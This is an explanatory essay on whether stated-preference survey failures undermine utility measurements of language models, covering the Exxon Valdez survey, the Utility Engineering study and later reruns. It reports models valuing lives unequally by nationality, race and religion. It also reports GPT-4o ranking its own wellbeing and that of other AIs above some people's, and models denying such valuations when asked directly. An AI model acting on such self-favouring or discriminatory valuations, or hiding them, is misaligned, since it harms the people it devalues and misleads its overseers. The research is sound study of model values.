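# Do the known failures of stated-preference surveys undermine utility measurements of language models?

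## Measuring value by asking: from environmental surveys to language models

Stated-preference methods estimate what people value from their answers to hypothetical questions. Revealed-preference methods infer it from what people do, such as paying more for a house beside a park. Economists built stated-preference methods for goods that have no market price, such as clean rivers, clear air and wilderness. Researchers now ask large language models similar questions, having a model choose between pairs of outcomes and then fitting a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Utility Engineering* to argue that large models hold coherent values. By then, economists had argued for decades over whether survey answers measure value at all, and the faults they found in people's answers may also be present in a model's.

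### Why economists ask people what a good is worth

A government that weighs a project's benefits against its costs needs both in the same unit, but many public goods have no price. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, pointed out that leaving such a good out of the calculation gives it a value of zero, while forbidding harm to it whatever the cost gives it an infinite value.

Markets offer indirect evidence about some of these goods. Visitors spend time and money to reach a lake, and buyers pay more for houses where the air is cleaner. But the economist John Krutilla observed in 1967 that people may care about a wilderness they never intend to visit. Economists call this existence value or passive use value. People don't have to buy anything or travel anywhere to enjoy it, so it can't be inferred from their behaviour, and economists generally accept that only a survey can estimate it.

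Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, trace the idea of stated-preference surveys to two economists of the 1940s, Bowen and Ciriacy-Wantrup. Bowen thought voting was the closest substitute for consumer choice and suggested that polling a representative sample could stand in for a vote. Paul Samuelson objected in 1954 that each person has a selfish reason to misstate how much they want a public good. Robert Davis nevertheless ran the first survey of this kind for his 1963 Harvard dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods. The interviewer acted as a seller looking for the highest bid. Davis later found that a survey estimate was similar to one based on travel costs. The method is called contingent valuation because the values depend on the market that the survey describes.

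### The Exxon Valdez dispute

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. One estimate that Carson cites put the direct loss from missed recreation at only $4 million. But that year a federal court held in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that public authorities could also claim compensation for lost passive use value, so a large claim against Exxon would rest mainly on a survey.

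Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe the survey they ran for the State of Alaska after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire. Interviewers then visited a national sample of households and used almost half of a 40-minute interview to explain the damage and a plan for escort ships that would prevent a similar spill. Respondents said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-time tax, set at random to one of four amounts. The share voting yes was 67 per cent at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120.

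From these votes and a follow-up vote at a second amount, the team estimated that the median household would pay about $30. The first votes alone suggest a higher figure, since half of those who faced a $60 tax accepted it, and the team acknowledged that follow-up votes bias the estimate downwards. The team multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get a total of $2.8 billion. Using the mean from a more flexible model of the same answers, instead of the median, gives $7.19 billion.

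Economists kept arguing about the method after Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. Consultants to the oil industry had run surveys of their own, on other goods, and they presented the results at a conference Exxon sponsored in Washington in March 1992. They argued that answers barely changed with the amount of a good on offer, and depended heavily on what else respondents were asked to value and how the interviewer put the question. A government panel under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow then gave the method qualified support, subject to strict guidelines. Portney, who had sat on the panel, called the battle "spirited (and occasionally mean-spirited)" in *The Contingent Valuation Debate* (1994).

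The dispute over contingent valuation has not ended. An OECD review of the method quotes Jerry Hausman's 2012 verdict that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". Both camps had a stake in the outcome. Exxon paid for much of the early criticism, and Carson and Hanemann, two of the method's main defenders, worked on Alaska's study.

### From votes to a value

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the largest amount that a person would give up to obtain a good. More exactly, it is the payment that leaves the person as well off with the good as they were without it. Let v(q, y) be the utility of someone with income y when the good stands at level q. If a policy raises the good from q₀ to q₁, then WTP is the amount that satisfies

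v(q₁, y − WTP) = v(q₀, y).

An interviewer could ask for this figure directly, but the Alaska team used the referendum format, in which each respondent votes yes or no on a policy at one stated cost and the researcher varies the cost between respondents. This format partly answers Samuelson's objection. If the government can make everyone pay once the policy passes, a respondent who thinks the vote may count cannot gain by voting dishonestly. A single vote shows only whether WTP is above or below the stated cost, so the researcher needs many votes at several costs and a statistical model to connect them.

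That model is usually a random utility model, in which each option has an average utility plus noise, so that choices are a matter of probability. In the simplest version, a person's utility without the policy is α₀ + βy + ε₀, and with the policy at cost t it is α₁ + β(y − t) + ε₁. The ε terms are the noise. The person votes yes when the second sum is larger, which happens when

α − βt + η > 0,

where α = α₁ − α₀ and η = ε₁ − ε₀. Here α is the average gain in utility from the policy if it were free, and β is the utility of one dollar. If η follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal, the probability of a yes vote is the logit:

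Pr(yes | t) = 1/[1 + exp(−(α − βt))].

The median WTP is the cost at which yes and no are equally likely. That occurs when α − βt = 0, so the median is α/β.

Suppose that α = 3 and β = 0.002. The median WTP is then 3/0.002 = $1,500. The model predicts 95 per cent yes votes at no cost, 88 per cent at $500, 50 per cent at $1,500 and 5 per cent at $3,000. We can estimate the value only because yes votes fall as the cost rises. If β is zero, the share stays at 95 per cent whatever the cost, and α/β is undefined. If the curve is nearly flat, the estimate is unreliable. With α still at 3, a β of 0.0001 implies a WTP of $30,000 and a β of 0.00005 implies $60,000, yet the predicted votes at $3,000 differ by less than one percentage point, so a few stray answers could double the estimate.

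Language models do produce flat curves. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published referendum on water quality. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, including those with a cost of $3,000 a year for five years on a household income of $75,000. These votes don't show that the model places a very high value on clean water, because a habit of answering yes would produce the same result.

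The noise also means something different for a model. In a household survey, it includes differences between people and whatever the researcher cannot observe about them. Carson and Hanemann mention repeatedly questioning one person instead, but set the idea aside as impractical. This is easy with a language model, and Alexander and Kling drew ten answers to every question. The slope of the resulting curve describes how one model's answers vary from draw to draw, whereas the slope of the Alaska curve mostly reflects differences among Americans.

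### Rankings and magnitudes

Evaluators of language models more often use a forced choice, a question that offers two options and allows no neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues showed models two descriptions of the state of the world, asked which they preferred, and told them to reply only with "A" or "B". They then fitted a random utility model with normal noise to the answers. Because the question includes no price, the result is in units of utility, not dollars.

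The mathematics of language models gives a reason to expect random utility models to suit them. Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* that the softmax, the formula a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities for its next token, has the same mathematical form as the logit for many options. But the options in the softmax are tokens, the fragments of text that a model outputs, so a high score for the token "A" may reflect the outcome labeled "A" or only the label.

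How much the fitted numbers mean depends on whether they are ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal utility function records only order. If a respondent prefers x to y and y to z, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent those preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences fix a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, which change the numbers but keep their order. In a cardinal utility function, the gaps between the numbers also have meaning. The analyst can still choose the zero point and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio of one gap to another stays fixed.

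A ranking of single lives cannot show that a model would trade ten lives in one country for one in another. If the model ranks saving one person in country B above saving one in country A, the first gain could be ten times the second, or 1.01 times. To say that one life counts for ten, the analyst has to measure each gain against saving nobody and find that one is ten times the other. A ranking can support a narrower claim. If the model shows no preference between saving ten people in A and saving one in B, it ranks those two options equally. But an exchange rate read off a fitted curve usually extends to quantities that nobody put to the model, and the curve's shape depends on the relative sizes of the gains.

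Since each answer is only "A" or "B", utility gaps have to be inferred from how often the model picks each option, together with an assumption about the noise. Under the logit, an option chosen 75 per cent of the time lies 1.1 units above its rival, and one chosen 99 per cent of the time lies 4.6 units above. If the model picks the same option every time, any sufficiently large gap fits the data, so the order is clear but the magnitude is unknown, which is the forced-choice counterpart of the flat vote curve.

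### Four ways in which answers can fail

Four kinds of failure recur in the dispute over contingent valuation, and each has a possible counterpart in language models.

- Scope insensitivity is a failure of the stated value to change, or to change enough, when the quantity of the good changes.
- Embedding occurs when a good receives one value on its own and a different value as part of a larger package.
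- Anchoring is the pull that a number in the question exerts on the value in the answer.
- Framing dependence is a change in the answer that follows from a change in wording or presentation that should not matter.

The statistical fit can be good despite any of these problems. Respondents who ignore quantity can still vote "no" more often as the cost rises, and the logit will then estimate α/β precisely.

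### Whose preference a model reports

A survey of households asks people about their own preferences. A researcher can ask a language model for its own preferences, for advice to a user, or for an imitation of a person. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to measure the model's own preferences. Alexander and Kling told their models that they were advising a four-person household, partly because this gives a standard for calling an answer wrong: an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, whatever the adviser's own preferences. An imitation is judged by whether it matches real people. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the prompt assigns the model a persona and tells it to respond as that person would, "not as an AI".

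Evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to the others. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated WTP from models' choices without telling them anything about a user. In one case, adding a persona made a model choose the cheapest option every time. Models can also imitate people poorly. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that simulated answers diverged from those of real participants, and that detailed personas did not systematically bring them closer than featureless ones. Even a good match would not establish the model's own values, because, as *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) argues, agreement between human and model choices does not show that the same mechanism produced them.

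The roles also partly overlap. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In a separate context, they asked the same models to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. In GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the supposedly random picks correlated with the model's stated preferences.

The setting in which a model is asked can affect its answer more than the role it is given. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 how to divide a £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity. In isolated queries, it gave the whole sum to the charity 20 times out of 20, both as a participant and as an adviser. In live conversations with people who faced the decision, it suggested an amount about 64 per cent of the time,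 and the average suggestion was £36.70.

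## The case that forced choices reveal a utility function

A model may divide a lottery prize one way in an isolated query and another way in conversation, yet still have steady preferences within each setting. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, make the fullest case that large models have such preferences.

The argument borrows a result from decision theory. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes (completeness) and never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x (transitivity). For a finite list of outcomes, some utility function then represents its preferences. Researchers can therefore look for a utility function in the pattern of answers to many questions. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models nearly meet both conditions, and that more capable models come closer. They concluded that the models have value systems of their own and don't merely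 repeat scattered biases from their training text.

### Asking the questions

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself ("You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's"). Others describe events in the wider world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, a government shutdown, an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.

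Each prompt begins, "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world ..." It then lists two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B. The team gave these prompts to 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones, ranging from small models that run on a laptop to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

The researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1, which samples answers according to the model's own probabilities. Then they swapped the order of the two outcomes and asked ten more times. If a model picks x in 16 of the 20 answers, the estimated probability that it prefers x is 80 per cent. If a model always answers "A", pooling the two orders gives an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

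The team sampled each answer independently, so the models could not remember earlier answers and keep later ones in line with them, as a person filling in a long survey can. Consistency between the models' answers must therefore have some other source.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so the team asked about 8,965 of them, or roughly 7 per cent. They started with a random network that paired each outcome with two others, and fitted a first set of utilities to the answers. They then chose new pairs in batches of up to 500, favouring outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and whose estimated utilities were close. After the first fit, asking about a kayak and a horse may settle which ranks higher, while asking about a kayak and an asteroid strike adds little. The team refitted the utilities after every batch. For the same number of questions,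 this procedure predicted the models' choices better than picking pairs at random.

### Fitting the utilities

The team used a Thurstonian model, a random utility model with normal noise. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx². The draws for x and y are independent, so the difference between them is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The respondent picks x when the difference is above zero. The probability of that is

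P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)],

where x ≻ y means that the respondent prefers x to y, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose that μx is 0.9 and μy is 0.3, with variances of 0.20 and 0.16. The gap between the means is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6. The model should then pick x with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time. With the same gap but more noise, so that the variances summed to 1.44, the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent.

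Fitting the model means searching for a mean and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones. The means are the Thurstonian utilities, and their zero point and unit are arbitrary.

### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare goods that come in quantities, the team wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country, and estimated the utility of each in the same way. They then drew a curve through the results for each good:

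U(N) = a ln N + b.

Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a determines how much utility rises each time the quantity doubles. That increase is always a times ln 2, whether the number of lives goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

The team dropped any good whose logarithmic curve missed the estimated utilities by a mean squared error of more than 0.05, or a typical miss of about 0.22 units. The remaining curves fit closely. The Thurstonian model doesn't require utilities to follow a logarithm, so the close fit is a finding about the models' answers, although the cut-off removed the goods whose curves fit poorly.

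An exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two curves reach the same height. For goods i and j, this means

aᵢ ln Nᵢ + bᵢ = aⱼ ln Nⱼ + bⱼ.

Subtracting bᵢ, dividing by aᵢ and taking exponentials gives

Nᵢ = Nⱼ^(aⱼ/aᵢ) × exp[(bⱼ − bᵢ)/aᵢ].

If both goods have the same slope a, this simplifies to

Nᵢ/Nⱼ = exp[(bⱼ − bᵢ)/a],

and a single rate holds at every quantity. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that saving one life in country J has a utility 1.15 units above saving one in country I. The rate is exp(2.3), so about ten lives in I equal one in J. Because the slope divides the gap inside an exponential, a flatter curve would turn the same gap into a much larger rate.

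When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. With slopes of 0.5 for I and 0.6 for J and the same gap, the rate is still 10 to 1 for a single life in J, but 25 to 1 for a hundred lives. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparison from i to j with the comparison from j to i to report one number for each pair of goods. The resulting rates are reciprocal, which lets the researchers express every country's rate relative to a single reference country.

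### What GPT-4o's rates looked like

The team's best-known result concerns GPT-4o and is now mainly of historical interest. The fitted curves gave about 10 lives in the United States the same utility as 1 life in Japan. They placed American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. A similar comparison by religion equated about 10 Christian lives with 1 atheist life.

The team also compared the wellbeing of named individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one equals a year in full health). In GPT-4o's choices, its own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents ranked above that of some people.

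GPT-4o may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues count this in favour of their method. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions, and this question is an obvious target for that training. The unequal rates become visible only when an analyst combines the answers to many separate comparisons.

### Do the choices cohere?

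A computer can fit utilities to any set of answers, even random ones, so the argument depends on how good the fit is. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Probability of a preference cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

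Average confidence is the share of the 20 answers that goes to the more popular outcome, averaged over all pairs. The team uses it as a rough measure of completeness. Random answers would score above 50 per cent because 20 of them seldom split evenly between two outcomes.

To measure accuracy, the team fitted the utilities without some randomly chosen pairs, then checked how often the model's more frequent choice in those pairs was the outcome with the higher fitted utility. GPT-4o's utilities were 92 per cent accurate. In many random pairs, though, the model clearly prefers one outcome, and a fairly crude ranking would predict those choices. The score is therefore stronger evidence for GPT-4o's broad ordering of outcomes than for its ordering of outcomes with similar utilities.

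The third measure tests transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and calculating how likely the model's preferences among them are to form a cycle. The paper's text gives a probability below 1 per cent for the largest models, but the logarithm reported for GPT-4o, −1.61, corresponds to about 2.5 per cent. Both figures are far below the 33 per cent for random answers.

All three measures improve with capability. Across the models, accuracy correlates at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that the team uses as a stand-in for general capability, and confidence correlates at 0.87. This trend is central to the team's view that values emerge as models grow, though stronger models may just read the questions more reliably.

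The coherence may not extend to every subject. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested models on trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare.

Coherence also doesn't show what the utilities represent. Any stable rule that scores outcomes one at a time will produce transitive choices. For example, if a model always picked the longer description, its choices would contain no cycles (ties aside), and a utility function would predict the held-out ones almost perfectly. To show that the utilities act as values, the team needed results that such a rule would be unlikely to produce.

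### Lotteries and stepping stones

Some of that evidence comes from gambles. The utilities 100, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1, but they differ over a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 50 per cent chance of the worst. On the first set of numbers the gamble is worth 50.5, far more than the middle outcome. On the second it is worth exactly 2, the same as the middle outcome. Choices that involve gambles can therefore tell apart two scales that agree on every ranking. If they consistently follow the expected-utility rule,

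U(L) = Σ p(o)U(o),

where L is the lottery and p(o) is the chance of outcome o, the gaps between utilities carry information as well as their order.

Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the list of outcomes. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores. They found a weaker trend in the same direction for events with no stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

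This is the team's best evidence about magnitudes, but it is imprecise. Even in the best models, the average error on ordinary lotteries was around 0.3, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. With an error that large, estimates of how much better one outcome is than another could differ meaningfully.

The team also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one, working hard gets Bob promoted 70 per cent of the time and burns him out otherwise, while not bothering gets him promoted 20 per cent of the time. If a model values hard work only for its results, the utility of hard work should be 0.7 times the utility of promotion plus 0.3 times the utility of burnout. Larger models came closer to this pattern. When the team substituted implausible probabilities, so that hard work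 made promotion less likely, the fit became much worse. The utilities therefore seem to reflect what the models have learned about how the world works. A rule based on the length or tone of the descriptions would not obviously produce this result.

Choices about money and time were also regular. The team offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years, and worked out which later sum the models treated as equal to the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Studies of people often find the same shape. The main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve, so it can't show how common such regularity is.

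### Evidence from inside the models

A forced choice shows only which letter the model picks. With open models, researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time, without an alternative or letter labels, and recorded the activations. They then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict each outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance.

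The probes predicted choices little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Llama 3.3 70B their accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the answers. So when a large model reads a single outcome, its activations contain much of the information needed to predict whether it will choose that outcome over others. This counts against the idea that the preference comes only from the letters "A" and "B" or from the side-by-side comparison.

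If a probe can predict a model's utilities from its activations, that doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses. A probe can pick up anything that correlates with the utilities, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds. To show that the activations drive the choice, researchers would have to alter them and see whether the choice changes in the predicted way.

The team did intervene by retraining a model. They simulated an assembly of US citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's preferences on about 10,000 forced choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Its political leaning on a separate list of policy proposals also shifted. The training therefore changed more than the model's answers to the questions it was trained on.

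### Free answers

If utilities guide a model's behaviour, they should predict what it writes when it doesn't have to choose from lettered options. The team asked models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They separately estimated the utility each model assigned to saving each painting, then checked whether the model had named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

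That test is much stricter when there are many paintings to choose from than when there are two or three. It shows that the preferences persist when the format changes. But naming a painting in an imaginary fire is still a stated preference, and other experiments are needed to find out whether models act on their utilities.

### Stability across versions of the question

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the measurements with superficial changes to the prompt, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

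- They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They put the question after long records of software-engineering work that had nothing to do with it.

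For each change, the team reports a strong correlation between the two sets of utilities, well above that for randomly generated utilities. Correlations stayed above 0.99 when the temperature changed. The team also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points along the software records and found almost no drift.

When a model was told to answer as particular politicians, the utilities measured from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those from its answers as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. These imitations reveal nothing about the model's own values, but they do show that the measured utilities depend on the values the model is prompted to express.

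The correlations support the broad ranking better than they support exchange rates. The outcomes range from global catastrophe to large gifts of money, and a correlation across such a wide range stays high even if individual utilities move by a few tenths of a unit. A shift that small could still change the exchange rate between two countries considerably. Rewording the same brief question also doesn't test everything that might matter, such as whether the prompt makes clear what happens to the people in the option the model rejects.

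The utilities of models from different developers also became more alike as capability rose. Agreement between independent instruments usually supports a measurement, but these models aren't independent, and the team suspects that overlapping training data caused the convergence.

### What changed in the published version

The NeurIPS version keeps the main findings and adds the comparison with random answers. It moves the exchange rates to an appendix but leaves the GPT-4o figures unchanged. The original conclusion referred to "genuine internal utilities", and the later one drops "genuine".

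In a new section on limitations, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the question doesn't specify a common starting point. A model that treats cancer as already cured may give a low utility to news of a cure, because the news would change nothing. Utilities from different models are therefore not perfectly comparable, although Mazeika and colleagues report little distortion in practice. They also accept that utilities handle some moral rules awkwardly, since an absolute prohibition, for example, would need an infinite value.

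The prompt requires a single-letter answer, so a model can't reason in writing before it chooses. In an online discussion of the first version, Mazeika wrote that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one, and that the team would soon add these results. The NeurIPS version doesn't include them. If they hold up, the 10-to-1 rate describes GPT-4o's answers without written reasoning, and evaluators would have to measure separately how a model chooses after reasoning.

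### The rerun on newer models

In October 2025, a researcher who publishes as Arctotherium (2025) reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. The models in the original experiment were by then well behind the most advanced ones. Arctotherium kept the method but used new categories, including race, sex and immigration status, and had the models choose which people to save from terminal illness.

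Most of the models again produced unequal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person at one eighth of saving a Black person and one eighteenth of saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people at about one twentieth of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results much like GPT-5's. Differences between the sexes were usually smaller and tended to favour women. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people almost equally across both race and sex, which Arctotherium believed its developer, xAI, had intended.

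The rerun shows that large exchange rates also appear in models other than GPT-4o, and in models from more than one company. Arctotherium acknowledges that a user who tries can get a model to produce almost any text, and presents the results as a description of default behaviour. The rerun repeated only the original study's exchange rates, not its tests with lotteries, probes or free answers.

Its results on immigration are hard to reconcile with a model placing a stable value on people. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in that category, and about 7,000 times as highly as US immigration enforcement (ICE) agents. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, just above ICE agents. The two phrases describe largely the same people, so the wording must account for much of the difference.

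## The case that the question creates the answer

A model that ranks "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" near the bottom may be responding to the phrases rather than the people. Critics of contingent valuation similarly argue that human respondents can give answers, even orderly ones, without ever having held the preference the survey is meant to find. If language models do the same, a well-fitting utility function describes how a model responds to one type of question but may not describe a stable preference.

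### Answers without preferences

Researchers can't check a stated value for wilderness against a market, because none exists. Diamond and Hausman (1994) argued in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* that survey answers must therefore at least be consistent with one another, and they knew of no survey that had passed the necessary tests. The method's defenders blamed the failures on badly run surveys. Diamond and Hausman thought that respondents lacked the preferences the surveys were meant to measure, in which case a better questionnaire would not help.

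Hausman was then less pessimistic than Diamond, but eighteen years later, in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he conceded that Diamond had been right. People still overstated what they would pay, demanded far more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and gave answers that did not reflect how much of the good was on offer. Hausman believed that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly", and wanted policymakers to give such studies no weight until researchers had solved these problems.

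A reply, *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013), called this dismissal unwarranted but did not claim that the defenders had won. The OECD review notes that some anomalies first found in surveys also occur in real markets. That weakens the case against surveys in particular, but it doesn't show that people have stable preferences, since shoppers may make up their valuations too.

According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a paper from the opposing camp, Diamond, Hausman and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman testified for oil and chemical companies before the Arrow–Solow panel.

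### Dollars as an expression of attitude

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* that someone who names a sum for saving the peregrine falcon is expressing an attitude rather than an economic preference. An attitude is a feeling for or against something, and it can be weak or strong. The person could express the same feeling through a rating, a vote or a donation. People form attitudes to one thing at a time, without weighing it against alternatives. An attitude also depends on how the thing is described, and often on a mental picture of a typical example, such as one bird soaked in oil, so the number of birds may hardly matter.

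Part of the evidence came from 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who each judged some of 37 public issues on one of four scales: WTP for a remedy, political support for it, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem. The scales ranked the issues similarly, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, only slightly below the reliability of the individual scales (0.85 to 0.90). Asking how important each problem was would therefore have produced almost the same ranking as asking for dollar amounts.

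The dollar amounts were less informative than the ranking. Differences between issues explained 4 per cent of the variation in WTP, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for the other scales. When the researchers kept only each person's ranking of the issues, the figure for WTP rose to 23 per cent, close to the 26 to 28 per cent for the others. Kahneman and colleagues compare this with experiments in which listeners assign numbers to the loudness of tones. Without a reference tone, some listeners use high numbers throughout and others low ones, but they largely agree on the ratios. Respondents may choose their general level of dollars just as arbitrarily.

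The way the question was asked could even reverse how people ranked two issues. Kahneman and colleagues built seven pairs of issues, each with one environmental and one public health problem. Among people who gave different sums for the two, 41 per cent offered more for public health. But when other people had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66 per cent of their choices favoured public health. The researchers suggest that people judge a single issue against others of its kind. Damage to coral reefs looks serious among environmental problems, but less serious beside a human illness.

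This finding partly favours the evaluators of language models, because a forced choice always puts two outcomes side by side. Kahneman and colleagues think choices may be more rational than isolated valuations if the comparison is broad enough. They don't think any format would recover one coherent ordering of everything a person cares about.

### Sensible differences around an arbitrary level

Invented answers can be quite regular, as *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found in six experiments.

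The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the other.

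In another experiment, researchers paid 132 people to listen to a high-pitched scream. After playing a 30-second sample, they asked some participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents for those asked about 10 cents and 60 cents for those asked about 50. Participants wanted more for longer sounds, at 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute, and the ratios between these amounts were about the same in every group. Anyone who saw only one group's answers would find a sensible relationship between payment and duration, and could not tell that an earlier question had set the overall level.

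In the experiment most similar to measuring an exchange rate between lives, Ariely and colleagues had 59 people choose between hearing the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, with no prices involved. They first asked a hypothetical question: would participants prefer a medium-sized drink or the sound, which lasted one minute for half of them and three minutes for the other half? The participants then made a long series of choices between drinks of three sizes and sounds of up to eight minutes. To avoid a drink, they would put up with an average of 82 seconds of sound after the one-minute question, but 162 seconds after the three-minute question. The longer sound in the first question nearly doubled the rate at which people traded one for the other, yet their choices still looked orderly, since they accepted more sound to avoid a larger drink.

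Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a wide range of acceptable values, so an irrelevant number can settle their first answer. People then remember that answer and keep later ones consistent with it. Someone who has said they would pay $25 for an average wine, for example, has to pay at least that much for a better one. This consistency with past answers makes their choices transitive, even without an earlier preference.

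The arbitrary numbers changed participants' prices for the sound but made no significant difference to where they ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

Arbitrary numbers probably move people's valuations less than the first experiments suggested. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a much smaller effect. The argument still holds, because even one clear case shows that people's valuations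 can be consistent with each other when their overall level is meaningless.

### Constructed or discovered?

Psychologists had already developed a general version of this view. Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people have ready-made values for familiar matters but must work out answers about unfamiliar ones from more basic values. Paul Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, drew on experiments with bets. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. No single ranking of the bets fits both answers, so the way people are asked must partly shape the preference it appears to measure.

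The economist Charles Plott proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He held that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. Inexperienced people act impulsively or seem confused, and their choices become more consistent as they learn. If he is right, Slovic's reversals show how people choose before they have learned, and a survey about an unfamiliar good measures their choices at that stage.

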